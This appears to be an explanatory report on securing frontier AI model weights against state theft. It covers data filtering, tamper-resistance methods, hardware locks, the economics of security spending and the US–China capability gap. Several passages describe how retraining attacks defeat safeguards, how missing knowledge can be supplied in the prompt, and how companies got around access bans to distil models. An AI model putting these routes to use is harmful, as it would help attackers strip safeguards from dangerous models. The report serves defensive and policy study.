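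In the best-known test, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, some on unfiltered text and some on filtered text. A program searched every document for terms linked to biological threats. The strictest version of the filter removed any document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. In a gentler version, a small language model rechecked some of the flagged documents. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

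O'Brien and colleagues then tested the models on fairly harmless biology as a proxy for knowledge useful to a weapon-maker. They first had to fix their multiple-choice test, because always picking the longest of the four answers would have scored 46%. On the repaired test, the filtered models scored much lower than the others, while doing about as well on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, had failed after several hundred steps or fewer.

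The main weakness of filtered models is that someone can supply the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the abstract with the question. Adding a safeguard that disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects prevented this, but no defence they tried withstood a combination of attacks. They point out that someone who can find the right document could read it themselves. This is reassuring for a small model that looks up a fact, but less so for a frontier model, which could combine hundreds of documents into a plan.

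Filtering may work better on larger models. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. With filtering, their largest models needed about 7,000 times as much computation to reach a given level in medicine. That figure is for a model that never sees the missing material, and a thief can supply it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered a model of about 1 billion parameters in the same way, and about 230,000 tokens of medical papers brought it level with an unfiltered model at predicting such papers.

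That is about a thousandth of the retraining that O'Brien's models resisted. The two experiments used different models and subjects, and predicting a paper's text is a different task from answering questions about it. Still, the gap shows that claims of resistance depend heavily on how recovery is defined.

A more direct challenge came in October 2026, when Rosati, Carbo and colleagues retested the Deep Ignorance models in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They found that the advantage of filtering could vanish or even reverse, although neither model's knowledge had changed before the retraining began. After 293 retraining updates, the filtered model scored 69.3% on the material used to retrain it, against 68.9% for the unfiltered one. In the ordinary comparison, the filtered model had reached only 58.5%. They conclude that filtering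 may do little or nothing to slow retraining.

They also prove that removing information cannot by itself guarantee slow relearning. How much a model knows is separate from how quickly it learns, just as someone who has never studied Spanish may still pick it up fast. Their experiment included only three runs of each attack, and the filtered model still scored lower on questions held back from retraining, at 54% against 60%. Even so, the results are enough to make the figure of 10,000 steps a poor basis for a security plan.

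Filtering still has one benefit after the retest, because the thief has to find the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues think good data may be the main obstacle for an attacker. They took their questions and retraining text from a biology, chemistry and hacking test that they say cost more than $200,000 to build, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. The need for such material could stop a small group without experts, but it would barely slow a state with its own weapons scientists and, by RAND's estimate, up to $1 billion to spend on the theft alone.

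### Why hacking is harder to remove than biology

Filtering suits subjects whose dangerous facts appear in a small share of documents that most users never need. It seems to do less against general tendencies, such as a willingness to write abusive text, which a model can learn from almost any source. Hacking ability poses a different problem. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that strong coding skills are valuable to ordinary customers and also useful for attacks.

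The Chinese company Moonshot reported a rare measurement of this in October 2026, when it announced its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro. It had noticed that the model's hacking ability rose steadily during the later stages of training, although nobody had set out to teach this. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company traced the increase to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

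Moonshot then gave the model recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the source code and a short hint, and counted how often it could turn a flaw into a working attack within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results alongside those of two other open-weight models:

| Model | Attacks completed |
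|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. But without them, the new training would have raised the score 57 points above Kimi K3's, and the cuts removed less than 10 of those points, about a sixth. Whoever runs the released model still has a far better hacking tool than Kimi K3. The new model also builds on K3's base, so it probably kept whatever K3 learned about hacking in earlier training.

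Moonshot curbed the hacking ability of its new Kimi model only to avoid releasing "open weights that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026). By its own figures it succeeded, since the released model does not beat DeepSeek's, while the version without the reduction would have. A developer that expects theft would need a larger reduction, because its closed model may be well ahead of anything the thief could download. It would also need to know how much ability retraining restores, which Moonshot's comparison does not cover because it includes only the model as released.

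Moonshot had to train an unfiltered version to make the comparison, and anyone who stole that version would have the full ability. Filtering limits what a thief gains only if the developer has no unfiltered copy or guards it much better than the filtered one.

### Making a model hard to retrain

Developers can also try to make it slow or unrewarding for a thief to retrain the model. In 2024 Tamirisa and colleagues introduced an influential method for this called TAR, which simulates retraining attacks during training and adjusts the weights so that these attacks achieve less.

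Later tests of TAR were disappointing. Hossain and colleagues attacked a version of Llama that TAR's developers had published, and its highest score for harmful help was only 0.12 below the unprotected model's. Its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning had also fallen from about 45% to 18%, although almost a third of that drop came from answers in the wrong format. Such a model would be slightly harder for a thief to misuse, but few customers would pay for it.

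Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven similar defences, including TAR, and none reliably withstood their attacks. Some did better against a weakened attack with at most 64 training steps and very little harmful data. One of these, Booster, cut a Qwen model's harm score from 0.56 to 0.07. Inventors of such defences often report resistance to thousands of steps, but outside testers have generally found that the best fail after several hundred. A thief can also try attacks that the inventors didn't think to test.

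The newest method starts earlier. Glarou and Jaggi trained models on text with most medical documents filtered out. Every 50 steps, they interrupted the training to make the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then measured how much medical text it took for each model to match one trained on unfiltered text.

| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
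|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 tokens | 390,000 tokens | 3 |
| 224 million | 120,000 tokens | 470,000 tokens | 4 |
| 521 million | 120,000 tokens | 1.58 million tokens | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 tokens | 2.09 million tokens | 20 |

The trend is encouraging because the advantage grew with model size, whereas a method that added such knowledge-blocking only after training showed no such growth. But 2.09 million tokens is about 1.5 million words, roughly 0.01% of the text on which Glarou and Jaggi trained the model. When they continued the retraining to 0.08%, the suppressed model did no worse on medical questions than one with token filtering alone.

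Nobody knows whether the ratio would keep rising up to frontier scale. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 2,700 times as many as the largest model in this experiment. Developers have reason to test the method on larger models, but for now a state could undo it at very little cost.

### Weights tied to a chip or a key

Unlike filtering or suppression, a lock leaves the model's abilities intact and tries to make the file useless without something the thief lacks. Confidential computing is the kind in commercial production. The weights stay encrypted until they reach a protected part of the processor, which first proves what software it is running. Nvidia's H100 was the first graphics processor to support this, according to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), and RAND recommends the technique for protecting weights.

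*AI Security Priorities* (2026) explains that, beyond the chip itself, a production system has to encrypt users' prompts and the model's answers in transit, protect the weights in the chip's memory, and isolate the computation from the rest of the server. Gomes reports that most working systems still depend on ordinary processors, which makes them practical for smaller models but not yet for frontier ones.

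Confidential computing is a way to prevent theft of usable weights, but like other encryption, it does nothing to limit a copy that a spy service already has in decrypted form.

Researchers have also tried to build a lock into the model. One early design, HPNN, gives accurate answers only with a secret key held in the device. *Toward Secure AI at the Edge* (2026) reports that later researchers recovered information about the key without reading it from the device.

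Newer designs are still experimental. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) describes a locked network whose key is a small set of its most important weights. The owner can update the network by changing only the key, but the method has yet to be extended to large language models. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (August 2026) proposes using secure hardware to license weights to a single device, and presents the idea as new. If researchers were still proposing the basic idea that recently, it is unlikely to protect a frontier model soon.

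The company Taalas has gone furthest in tying a model to its hardware, by making chips with one model's weights built permanently into the silicon. Each chip can produce about 17,000 tokens per second for one user, around ten times as fast as a graphics processor. Such a chip would be much harder to copy than a file. But the manufacturer needs the weights to design the chip, and the developer needs them to train the next version, so they still exist in an ordinary file. Each new model also requires a new chip, which is awkward for a company that updates its models every few months.

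Chips could in principle refuse to run weights without the developer's approval. Gomes notes that full controls of this kind are not yet available for most hardware, and a state could use older chips or make its own. Export controls may limit how many chips a thief has, but they don't make stolen weights harder to run on chips the thief already owns. No frontier developer appears to have deployed a model whose decrypted weights would be unusable to a thief with suitable chips.

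### The record of open-weight models

Publishing a model's weights gives everyone the access a thief would have, so open-weight models are the best real-world test of these safeguards. The safeguards have performed poorly on them. When UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American testing bodies, examined Kimi K3 in July 2026, its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks or carry out offensive operations. The testers compared it with American closed models, whose outer safeguards they had switched off to measure the models' full ability. A thief would get those models in much the same condition.

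Few developers have tested what happens when someone retrains their model for harmful purposes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies OpenAI's gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model known to have had such a test reported before release.

Some developers of biological models have filtered the training data of models they released. The data for Evo 2, a DNA model, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex life, and the data for ESM3-open, a protein model, excluded a large set of viral proteins. Researchers later found that retraining improved some of Evo 2's potentially dangerous abilities. As *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out, nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter, so it is hard to say how much protection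 remains.

Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced team could make it do after retraining, and treating it as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed model. A developer that expects theft has the same reason to judge its closed models this way, because a safety judgement that relies on filters and account checks no longer holds once someone steals the weights.

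A stolen closed model may be worse than an open release in one respect, because its developer gets no chance to prepare it for release. Moonshot knew it would publish Kimi K3.1 Pro and could remove abilities first. Z.ai let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 before it published the weights. A stolen model probably has every ability that paying customers wanted.

### Protecting the file or its contents

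Filtering is cheap compared with strong security. If it used 1% of the computation in a $200 million training run, a price close to RAND's figure for Gemini Ultra, it would cost at most $2 million. IFP's small trial version of a secure government facility would cost $37–50 million, and strong security for a whole company would cost far more. It is harder to compare what the two kinds of spending achieve.

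Suppose that a stolen copy would do 100 units of harm, 40 by helping people make biological weapons and 60 through hacking and faster AI research. If the chance of theft is 60%, the expected harm is 60 units. A filter that prevents three quarters of the biological harm would reduce the harm from a stolen copy to 70 units and the expected harm to 42. To achieve the same reduction through security alone, the developer would have to cut the chance of theft from 60% to 42%, which might take years.

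That assumes the copy reaches people who can't replace the missing knowledge. If the thief is a state with its own biologists, the filter might prevent only a tenth of the biological harm. The expected harm would then be 57.6, and better security could match this by lowering the chance of theft to 57.6%. These numbers are invented to illustrate how heavily the filter's value depends on who ends up with the copy.

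A filter is therefore most useful against criminals and small groups, and for removing abilities that few customers want. It also keeps some value however many copies spread, whereas security can't protect a model after the first successful theft. Filtering is less suited to AI research, the ability a rival state would want most, because a developer could not remove it without giving up much of the model's coding and reasoning. Better security does more to keep that ability from a rival than any safeguard now available in the weights.

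A developer can improve its security at any point, but it has to decide what data to filter before training begins. If tests on the finished model reveal an unexpected danger, the developer would have to retrain from an earlier stage.

### What defenders lose

Leaving an ability out of the weights denies it to every user, including defenders. A model that could not reason about attacks would have helped Mozilla less in repairing Firefox. Moonshot argues that open weights help organisations inspect older software that seldom gets a security review, but its cuts make the model somewhat worse at attacking that software, and possibly at showing the owners which flaws are serious.

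The loss can spread to neighbouring subjects. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, filtering out medicine also made the model worse at biology questions, and suppression made it slightly worse again. A developer that removed knowledge of dangerous viruses might likewise make its model less useful to people who develop vaccines.

One answer is to give trusted users a different model. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a training method that concentrates knowledge of a chosen subject in a small set of weights, which the developer can then delete. A single training run produces a full version for vetted researchers and a reduced one for everyone else. Like filtered models, the reduced version can probably still use the missing information if someone supplies it in the prompt. The full version still has to exist, but the developer could keep it on a few isolated machines, which are easier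 to guard than a service with millions of users.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest another arrangement, in which everyone uses the filtered model and trusted users can also search a separate database of sensitive material. A thief who took only the weights would not get the database. But the database may be far smaller than a frontier model's weights, so limits on outgoing traffic would do much less to slow its theft.

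## Whether expecting theft becomes an excuse for weak security

Filters, locks and guards all cost money, so a developer that expects theft has to decide how much protection is still worth buying. If it considers theft certain, it might see protection as a waste and spend little or nothing. A spy service could then steal the weights easily, and the theft would seem to confirm the developer's assumption, even though the assumption may have helped cause it.

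### How the prediction could fulfil itself

A simple model with invented numbers shows the loop. Suppose spies will certainly steal a model if its developer spends nothing extra on security, and that spending *s* million dollars reduces the chance:

chance of theft = 100/(100 + *s*)

The first $100 million spent on security halves the chance of theft, and each further dollar reduces it less. If a theft would cost the developer $900 million, its best choice is to spend $200 million, which lowers the chance to one in three. Spending plus expected loss then totals $500 million, compared with $900 million if it does nothing.

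Now suppose the developer underestimates the effect of security spending. Let *b* be the fraction of the real effect that it believes in, so *b* = 0 means it thinks spending changes nothing. It will spend 300√*b* − 100, or nothing if this is negative.

| Share of the real effect the developer believes in | Spending | Actual chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $200 million | 33% |
| 50% | $112 million | 47% |
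| 25% | $50 million | 67% |
| 11% or less | Nothing | 100% |

A developer can end up spending nothing on security if it thinks security works only about a ninth as well as it really does. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), which models companies that deploy AI, has the same kind of cut-off. In that model, a company spends nothing on defence if it expects the first dollar to save it less than a dollar.

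The developer in the bottom row loses its weights, as it predicted, and never learns that spending $200 million would have given it a two-in-three chance of keeping them. Its forecast was correct, because theft is certain at its level of spending, but it wrongly concluded that spending could not change the odds. A larger potential loss can persuade a developer to spend even if it doubts that spending helps much. If a theft would cost $3.6 billion, the developer gives up only when it believes spending has less than 3% of its actual effect. But if *b* is zero, no loss is large enough to make it spend.

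Security can also be worth investing in when it doesn't deter the attacker. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender who invests first and an attacker who responds. At some costs, the defender should invest in finding and repairing flaws even though attacking remains profitable. In one example, the attacker still has a one-in-three chance of getting in, but the investment more than halves the expected time the system is compromised. A shorter compromise would matter for weights because they take a long time to copy.

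### Brundage's smaller target

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, wrote *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* in early 2025. He uses "security doomers" to describe people who think AI systems can't be protected from sophisticated state attackers, or that protecting them would slow research too much to be worth it. He calls this view reasonable. A company whose competitors are only a few months behind could not accept a security measure that halved its speed. The company may also face no consequences for its weak security if nobody outside it learns of a theft.

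Brundage's answer is to concentrate on protecting the weights. Companies also have customer data, product plans, code and research ideas to guard, and he thinks trying to keep all of them from a state would cost too much. Weights are easier to protect because the files are so large and almost nobody needs to handle them directly. Even the company's own researchers can usually send requests to a model without being able to copy it. He imagines data centres whose cables carry only approved kinds of requests and answers, in limited amounts, and where several people must agree before any weights leave.

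He compares this to the master keys that underpin secure websites. Billions of people rely on these keys, but hardly anyone can access them, and their owners routinely keep them from being stolen. The comparison is encouraging about good design, but AI companies do not yet protect weights this well. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, notes that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own machines and laptops.

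Brundage wants stealing weights to cost much more than recreating them. That standard gets harder to meet as models become more expensive to train. A theft that costs $1 billion is a poor bargain if training an equivalent model costs $200 million, but a good one if training costs $5 billion.

Brundage would give up on protecting most research ideas, since someone can remember an idea and pass it on in a sentence or two. Aschenbrenner disagrees in Situational Awareness. He thinks only dozens of people at a laboratory need to know the key details of a particular breakthrough, so the company could vet and monitor them. In 2024 he considered protecting these ideas more urgent than protecting weights. If he is right about how much the ideas are worth, a rival with enough chips could use them to train its own model even if Brundage's plan worked perfectly. But a company that believes it must guard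 every idea is more likely to decide that the whole task is hopeless.

### Costs that no company wants to bear alone

A developer can spend too little even if it fully believes in security. In the earlier example, the developer counted only its own loss of $900 million. Suppose the total harm, including harm to everyone else, is $8.1 billion. The best amount to spend is then $800 million, which reduces the chance of theft to 11%. The developer still stops at $200 million because it doesn't bear the other $7.2 billion.

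Other companies' weak security also reduces a developer's incentive to invest, because excellent security is less useful if a spy can steal a similar model from a competitor. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) draws on 2003 work by Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal, who showed that when one organisation's weak protection raises its neighbours' risk, organisations that decide separately invest too little overall.

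Aschenbrenner calls the slowdown from security a tragedy of the commons, since it hurts a single laboratory more than it hurts the country. He adds that waiting will make the slowdown more painful, because he expects the government to demand a crackdown eventually and thinks companies that have tightened security gradually will lose less speed than those that start from nothing.

His warning against fatalism also depends on timing, because in 2024 he thought China had not yet begun its most extreme efforts. That is a reason for companies to start on security early, but his argument is weaker once a spy service has made frontier weights a top priority.

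Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team and now runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, is more hopeful about the engineering. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a talk from February 2024, he called securing weights one of the most tractable problems in AI safety. He said it requires some new hardware, but most of the work is applying methods that security engineers already understand. He pointed out that ordinary computers had become much harder to hack since 2000, and that Anthropic's security team had grown to a few dozen people in two years.

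Ladish also said he expected that a state had already stolen weights, but he didn't treat this as a reason to stop spending on security. Someone can therefore hold even the boldest version of the theft assumption without using it as an excuse for weak security. Companies might still not follow his advice because of the cost. He guessed that stopping the best state attackers would take about a third of an AI company's budget, and a company that paid this alone would fall behind, which is one reason he wants the government involved.

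Brundage would lower each company's security costs by sharing them. Governments and philanthropists could pay for better hardware protections and for open-source software that lets employees use a model without being able to copy it. Companies could publish what works so that others don't have to solve the same problems. He also points out that some security tools make work easier, such as single sign-on, which lets employees use one login for many services.

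### Greenblatt and jbash

The pessimists have a serious case, part of which appeared in an exchange on the forum LessWrong. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued that a company whose AI had sped up its research tenfold would need SL5. He wanted an 80 to 90% chance that China would fail to steal the weights within two years, even if China made the theft one of its three highest-priority cyberattacks of the year.

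The commenter jbash, who used to work in formal security, replied that the only way to achieve this was not to create the target. At first jbash thought Greenblatt meant an effort that was one of the top three priorities of the whole Chinese state. Even after Greenblatt clarified what he meant, jbash thought it unreasonable to expect anyone to protect a file in daily use against such an effort for two years.

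Greenblatt's target allows more risk of theft than it seems to. If the risk is the same every year, China would have a 5 to 11% chance of success each year and a 23 to 43% chance over five years. He also expected that developers might soon need protection against even larger efforts. The two agree that some risk of theft would remain, but disagree about whether a developer could reduce it to Greenblatt's target.

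Security experts disagree just as widely. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a LessWrong post by a member of the AI safety group Apollo Research, points out that some experts RAND interviewed thought SL3 measures would be enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best ones. This disagreement makes it hard to justify either certainty that theft will happen or confidence that SL5 would prevent it.

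jbash also argues that companies will never adopt the measures they need, because they wouldn't accept an isolated network or the restrictions on suppliers. In jbash's experience, clients who heard what real protection required would refuse, install something much weaker, and call it equivalent. Companies' plans give this some support. The newsletter AI Lab Watch found that their published safety policies aim only for SL3 or SL4, and warned that a company can't simply switch to SL5 when it needs it.

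The prediction that no company will adopt strict measures could also fulfil itself, because the decision depends partly on managers, who may find it convenient to hear. But jbash makes this prediction for a practical reason, which is that the necessary security would all but shut a company down and a competitor that didn't bother would take its place. Rules that applied to every competitor would weaken that reason.

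Strict security would also slow safety research. The Apollo researcher points out that much of this work requires many people to experiment on the most capable model. Under strict security, they would wait for approvals, see fewer of their colleagues' results and sometimes be unable to export their data. If spies got the weights anyway, the company would have slowed its research for less protection than it hoped. The post still describes this as a minimal burden for anyone building technology that might cause extreme harm.

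When another commenter asked what would be better, jbash leaned towards reducing the harm after a theft. That is easier to defend than spending nothing, because the money still goes towards reducing the danger. But moving all of the money is right only if better security has almost no effect on who gets the weights.

### Five attackers

Suppose five capable attackers each try to steal a model, and their chances of success are independent.

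| Each attacker's chance of success | Chance of at least one theft | Average number of thieves | Chance of two or more thieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 97% | 2.5 | 81% |
| 30% | 83% | 1.5 | 47% |
| 10% | 41% | 0.5 | 8% |

From the first row to the second, the average number of attackers who get the model falls by one, and the chance that several get it falls by almost half. Theft is still very likely, so someone who considers only whether the weights will be stolen may think the money was wasted. If each attacker has a 10% chance of success, theft is less likely than not.

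The same is true if jbash is right about the best attacker. Suppose one spy service has a 90% chance of success whatever the developer does, and better security lowers the other four attackers' chances from 50% to 10% each. The chance of at least one theft falls only from 99% to 93%, but the average number of thieves falls from 2.9 to 1.3. The Apollo researcher makes this argument without the numbers, saying that a leading state would not want terrorists to have the model either, so it has reason to protect its stolen copy.

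How much this matters depends on what the first thief does. If any theft soon leads to the weights appearing on the internet, the chance of at least one theft matters most, and the spending in the last example achieves little. The attackers' chances are also not really independent, since one flaw might let in all five. Fixing it would then stop more than one of them.

### What security specialists would fund

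*AI Security Priorities*, published in July 2026, tries to identify where effort across the field would do the most good. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society rated the importance of possible projects, and seven other experts estimated the effort each would take. A project's average importance depends mostly on how many people gave it the top mark, because that mark counted as 100 and the next one down as 10. The researchers calculated cost-effectiveness by dividing importance by the effort required, then dividing the result by the number of existing projects plus one.

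| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| A national strategy to deter theft and sabotage | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Sharing intelligence about threats with AI companies | 46.75 | 0.14 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Methods for auditing AI companies' security | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| A tamper-proof hardware module for weights | 35.54 | 0.03 |
| A shared collection of security guidance | 8.75 | 2.29 |

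The hardware that would do most to keep weights from a state is among the least cost-effective projects on this measure, partly because many others are already working on confidential computing and partly because it is hard. The measure favours cheap projects that nobody has started, such as the collection of guidance, even if they would barely hinder a spy service. The hardware's low scores may therefore support the pessimists less than they seem to.

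Auditing does well on both counts. It could also help break the loop, because a developer that underrates security needs evidence of what its spending achieves. One recommended auditing project is a study of whether companies that score well in security assessments suffer fewer incidents. If they don't, the pessimists will have better evidence than they have now.

The top-rated project, the deterrence strategy, would commit the United States to responses such as sanctions if a state stole weights. This is also a form of protection, since it aims to reduce how often states attempt theft, but it depends on knowing who the thief was. *AI Security Priorities* says the American government can usually identify the attacker in a major operation but finds it harder to prove this in public.

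By one estimate, companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with their own money, but SL5 would take at least five years and require government help. For several years, then, a developer could steadily improve its security and still expect a determined state to get in. Fatalism is most tempting during those years, but SL4 could still keep out many less determined attackers.

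These ratings are the opinions of a small group recruited largely through professional networks. Three of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and assessments to AI laboratories, and two of those are co-founders who own part of it. RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. The conflict of interest is a reason for caution, particularly about the auditing result, which could bring Irregular business.

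### Whether anyone has used the excuse

No developer or government official appears to have publicly refused to pay for security by arguing that theft is inevitable. Brundage names no company that holds the view he criticises. The security blogger Alec Muffett, who speaks only for himself, comes close to that view when he calls RAND's advice on protecting weights good policy but "utterly useless in the real world".

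The closest case among developers is Anthropic's policy change of February 2026, in which the company cited the difficulty of stopping top spies as a reason to promise less. Anthropic said it could no longer promise the strictest protections alone, and quoted RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. But it kept its existing protections and planned new security research, so it was not arguing that spending on security is pointless.

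GovAI's commentary warns that other companies could use the new policy as an excuse to weaken their own. But it says an honest account of what a company can do is better than a promise the company would not keep.

In his 2024 letter, Zuckerberg gave the likelihood of theft as a reason to publish weights, and a company has no need to guard weights it has published. He did not say that companies should leave closed weights unprotected.

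The lack of a clear case is only weak evidence that nobody treats expected theft as an excuse for weak security. A company that had given up on stopping spies would have little reason to tell its customers or the government. From outside, it would look much like a company that was saving money or hurrying to release its next model.

How a company prepares for the consequences of theft is more revealing. A company that sincerely expected to lose its weights would have reason to leave dangerous abilities out of its models, warn the people a thief might attack, and rehearse its response. In the LessWrong exchange, jbash doubted that companies would do this, because they would first have to admit that their protections will probably fail. Believing that theft is inevitable does not explain why a company would neither protect its weights nor prepare for their loss.

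## How much of a lead a stolen copy removes

How much a country should spend on protecting weights depends partly on how much of its lead a theft would remove. A rival whose best model is a year behind immediately gains a year of progress by stealing the leader's, while a rival a month behind gains only a month. Whether the rival then keeps up or falls behind again depends on things that are not in the stolen file, such as chips and the skill to train the next model.

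### What a thief gains and still lacks

The thief gets the developer's current model, which may be unreleased. The blogger scaling01 (2026) notes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. A thief who copied it that day would probably have had a stronger model than any on sale.

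Thieves can also adapt the stolen model to their own purposes through further training, or distil it by training other models on its outputs. A company that distils a rival's model through the public service has to avoid account bans and usually sees only the finished answers. Someone with the weights can read the model's full reasoning and the probability it assigns to every possible next token, for as many questions as their chips can handle. Thieves can also use the model for AI research, including writing code and running experiments.

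Someone who steals the weights learns the model's architecture, but not the training data, the training software or the many experiments that failed. If the developer trained the model on internal documents, the thief might get some of this information by questioning the model. Otherwise the thief still has to work out how to build the next model.

Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that GPT-4's weights would do little for China without the methods used to make them. In Situational Awareness, he guessed that American labs' secret methods could be worth as much to China as a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger, whereas export controls on chips raised Chinese labs' costs perhaps threefold. If he is right, a thief who takes only the weights misses something more valuable. But a spy service that can reach the weights may well have reached the code too.

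### Why chips still matter after a theft

The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, and stealing a model does not get around those restrictions. Even Moonshot, which owns the model Kimi K3, stopped taking new subscribers in July 2026 because demand was straining its supply of chips, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* (2026). In remarks to investors that leaked the same month, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model and could get 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years.

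After a theft, the effect of the controls depends on how many copies of the model the thief wants to run. Suppose the stolen model needs 64 chips, as Kimi K3 does, and each group of 64 can support 100 AI agents at once, an invented figure. Liang's 16,000 chips would then run 25,000 agents, and 200,000 chips would run 312,500. A shortage of chips would do little to stop a thief from looking for flaws in a power company's software, because a few dozen agents might be enough. Replacing a large part of a country's AI researchers would take far more agents.

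OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, a laboratory with 1,000 researchers working 250 days a year would use $600 million of AI annually. A thief would pay less, since list prices include the developer's profit, but would still have to find the chips. It would need more chips for experiments, because a research agent that proposes a new training method has to test it. Transformer reports that OpenAI planned to give its automated research "intern" about eight times as much effective compute as DeepSeek had in total, so DeepSeek could not have run the same programme even with a perfect copy of OpenAI's model.

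Theft may therefore make export controls more important, because chips become the main thing the rival lacks. The controls would be much less effective if better software let each chip run ten times as many agents. Chinese companies also get around the controls. Michael Kratsios, the White House's technology adviser, said that Moonshot almost certainly trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, either smuggled into China or rented remotely in Thailand. China's own chip supply is growing too, though slowly. Z.ai has built a one-gigawatt data centre that uses only domestic chips. Aschenbrenner expected China to outbuild the United States because it can add electricity faster, but so far China seems to be short of chips.

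### The measured gap

The usual figure for the American lead over China is seven months. Finke used it in July 2026 and took it from Epoch AI. Epoch combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which accounts for how hard each test is. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model's score and counts back to the last day when the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The first Chinese model to pass GPT-4 appeared in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4. That was the widest gap since 2023, and the narrowest was four months.

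Epoch's average ends in late 2025, and newer measurements vary. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, compared DeepSeek V4 with American models in April 2026 and found it eight months behind the frontier, as reported in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data on the length of tasks models can complete. The most recent figure is from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which counts the days open-weight models took to match scores closed models had already achieved. Comparing open with closed models is a fair substitute for comparing Chinese with American ones, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed.

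| Measurement | Models compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Chinese and American | 7 months on average |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's test of April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and American | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Open-weight and closed | 4 months on average |
| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight and closed | 4.4 months |
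| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed | 93 days |

The choice of test explains part of the spread. scaling01 found Kimi K3 only about a month and a half behind on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. That index gives a lot of weight to short coding tasks and work by agents. Raschka's figure also comes from an Artificial Analysis index, so it may understate how far behind the Chinese models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

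All of these figures measure how long ago the leader had the capabilities the rival has now. A theft instead saves the time the thief would have needed to build the leader's current model itself. scaling01 estimated in July that Chinese developers would match Mythos Preview about 9 to 11 months after its announcement, roughly twice the backward-looking gap. Kimi K3.1 Pro's results suggest that this estimate was too long, but the time needed to catch up is still the better measure of what a theft is worth. The published figures also leave out American companies' unreleased models, which are the ones a spy service would most like to have.

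Months are an awkward unit for measuring a lead because progress speeds up. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz put the model about six months behind. He wrote that the gap was shorter than before "but the months are denser now". Mozilla estimates that with a 4.4-month lead, the best closed models can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones can.

### The advisory on distillation

Some of the catching up may already come from copying. In a September 2026 joint advisory, the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They believe the Chinese government probably knew. The agencies say the companies got around regional bans through resellers called "transfer stations", shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers, and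 switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked one.

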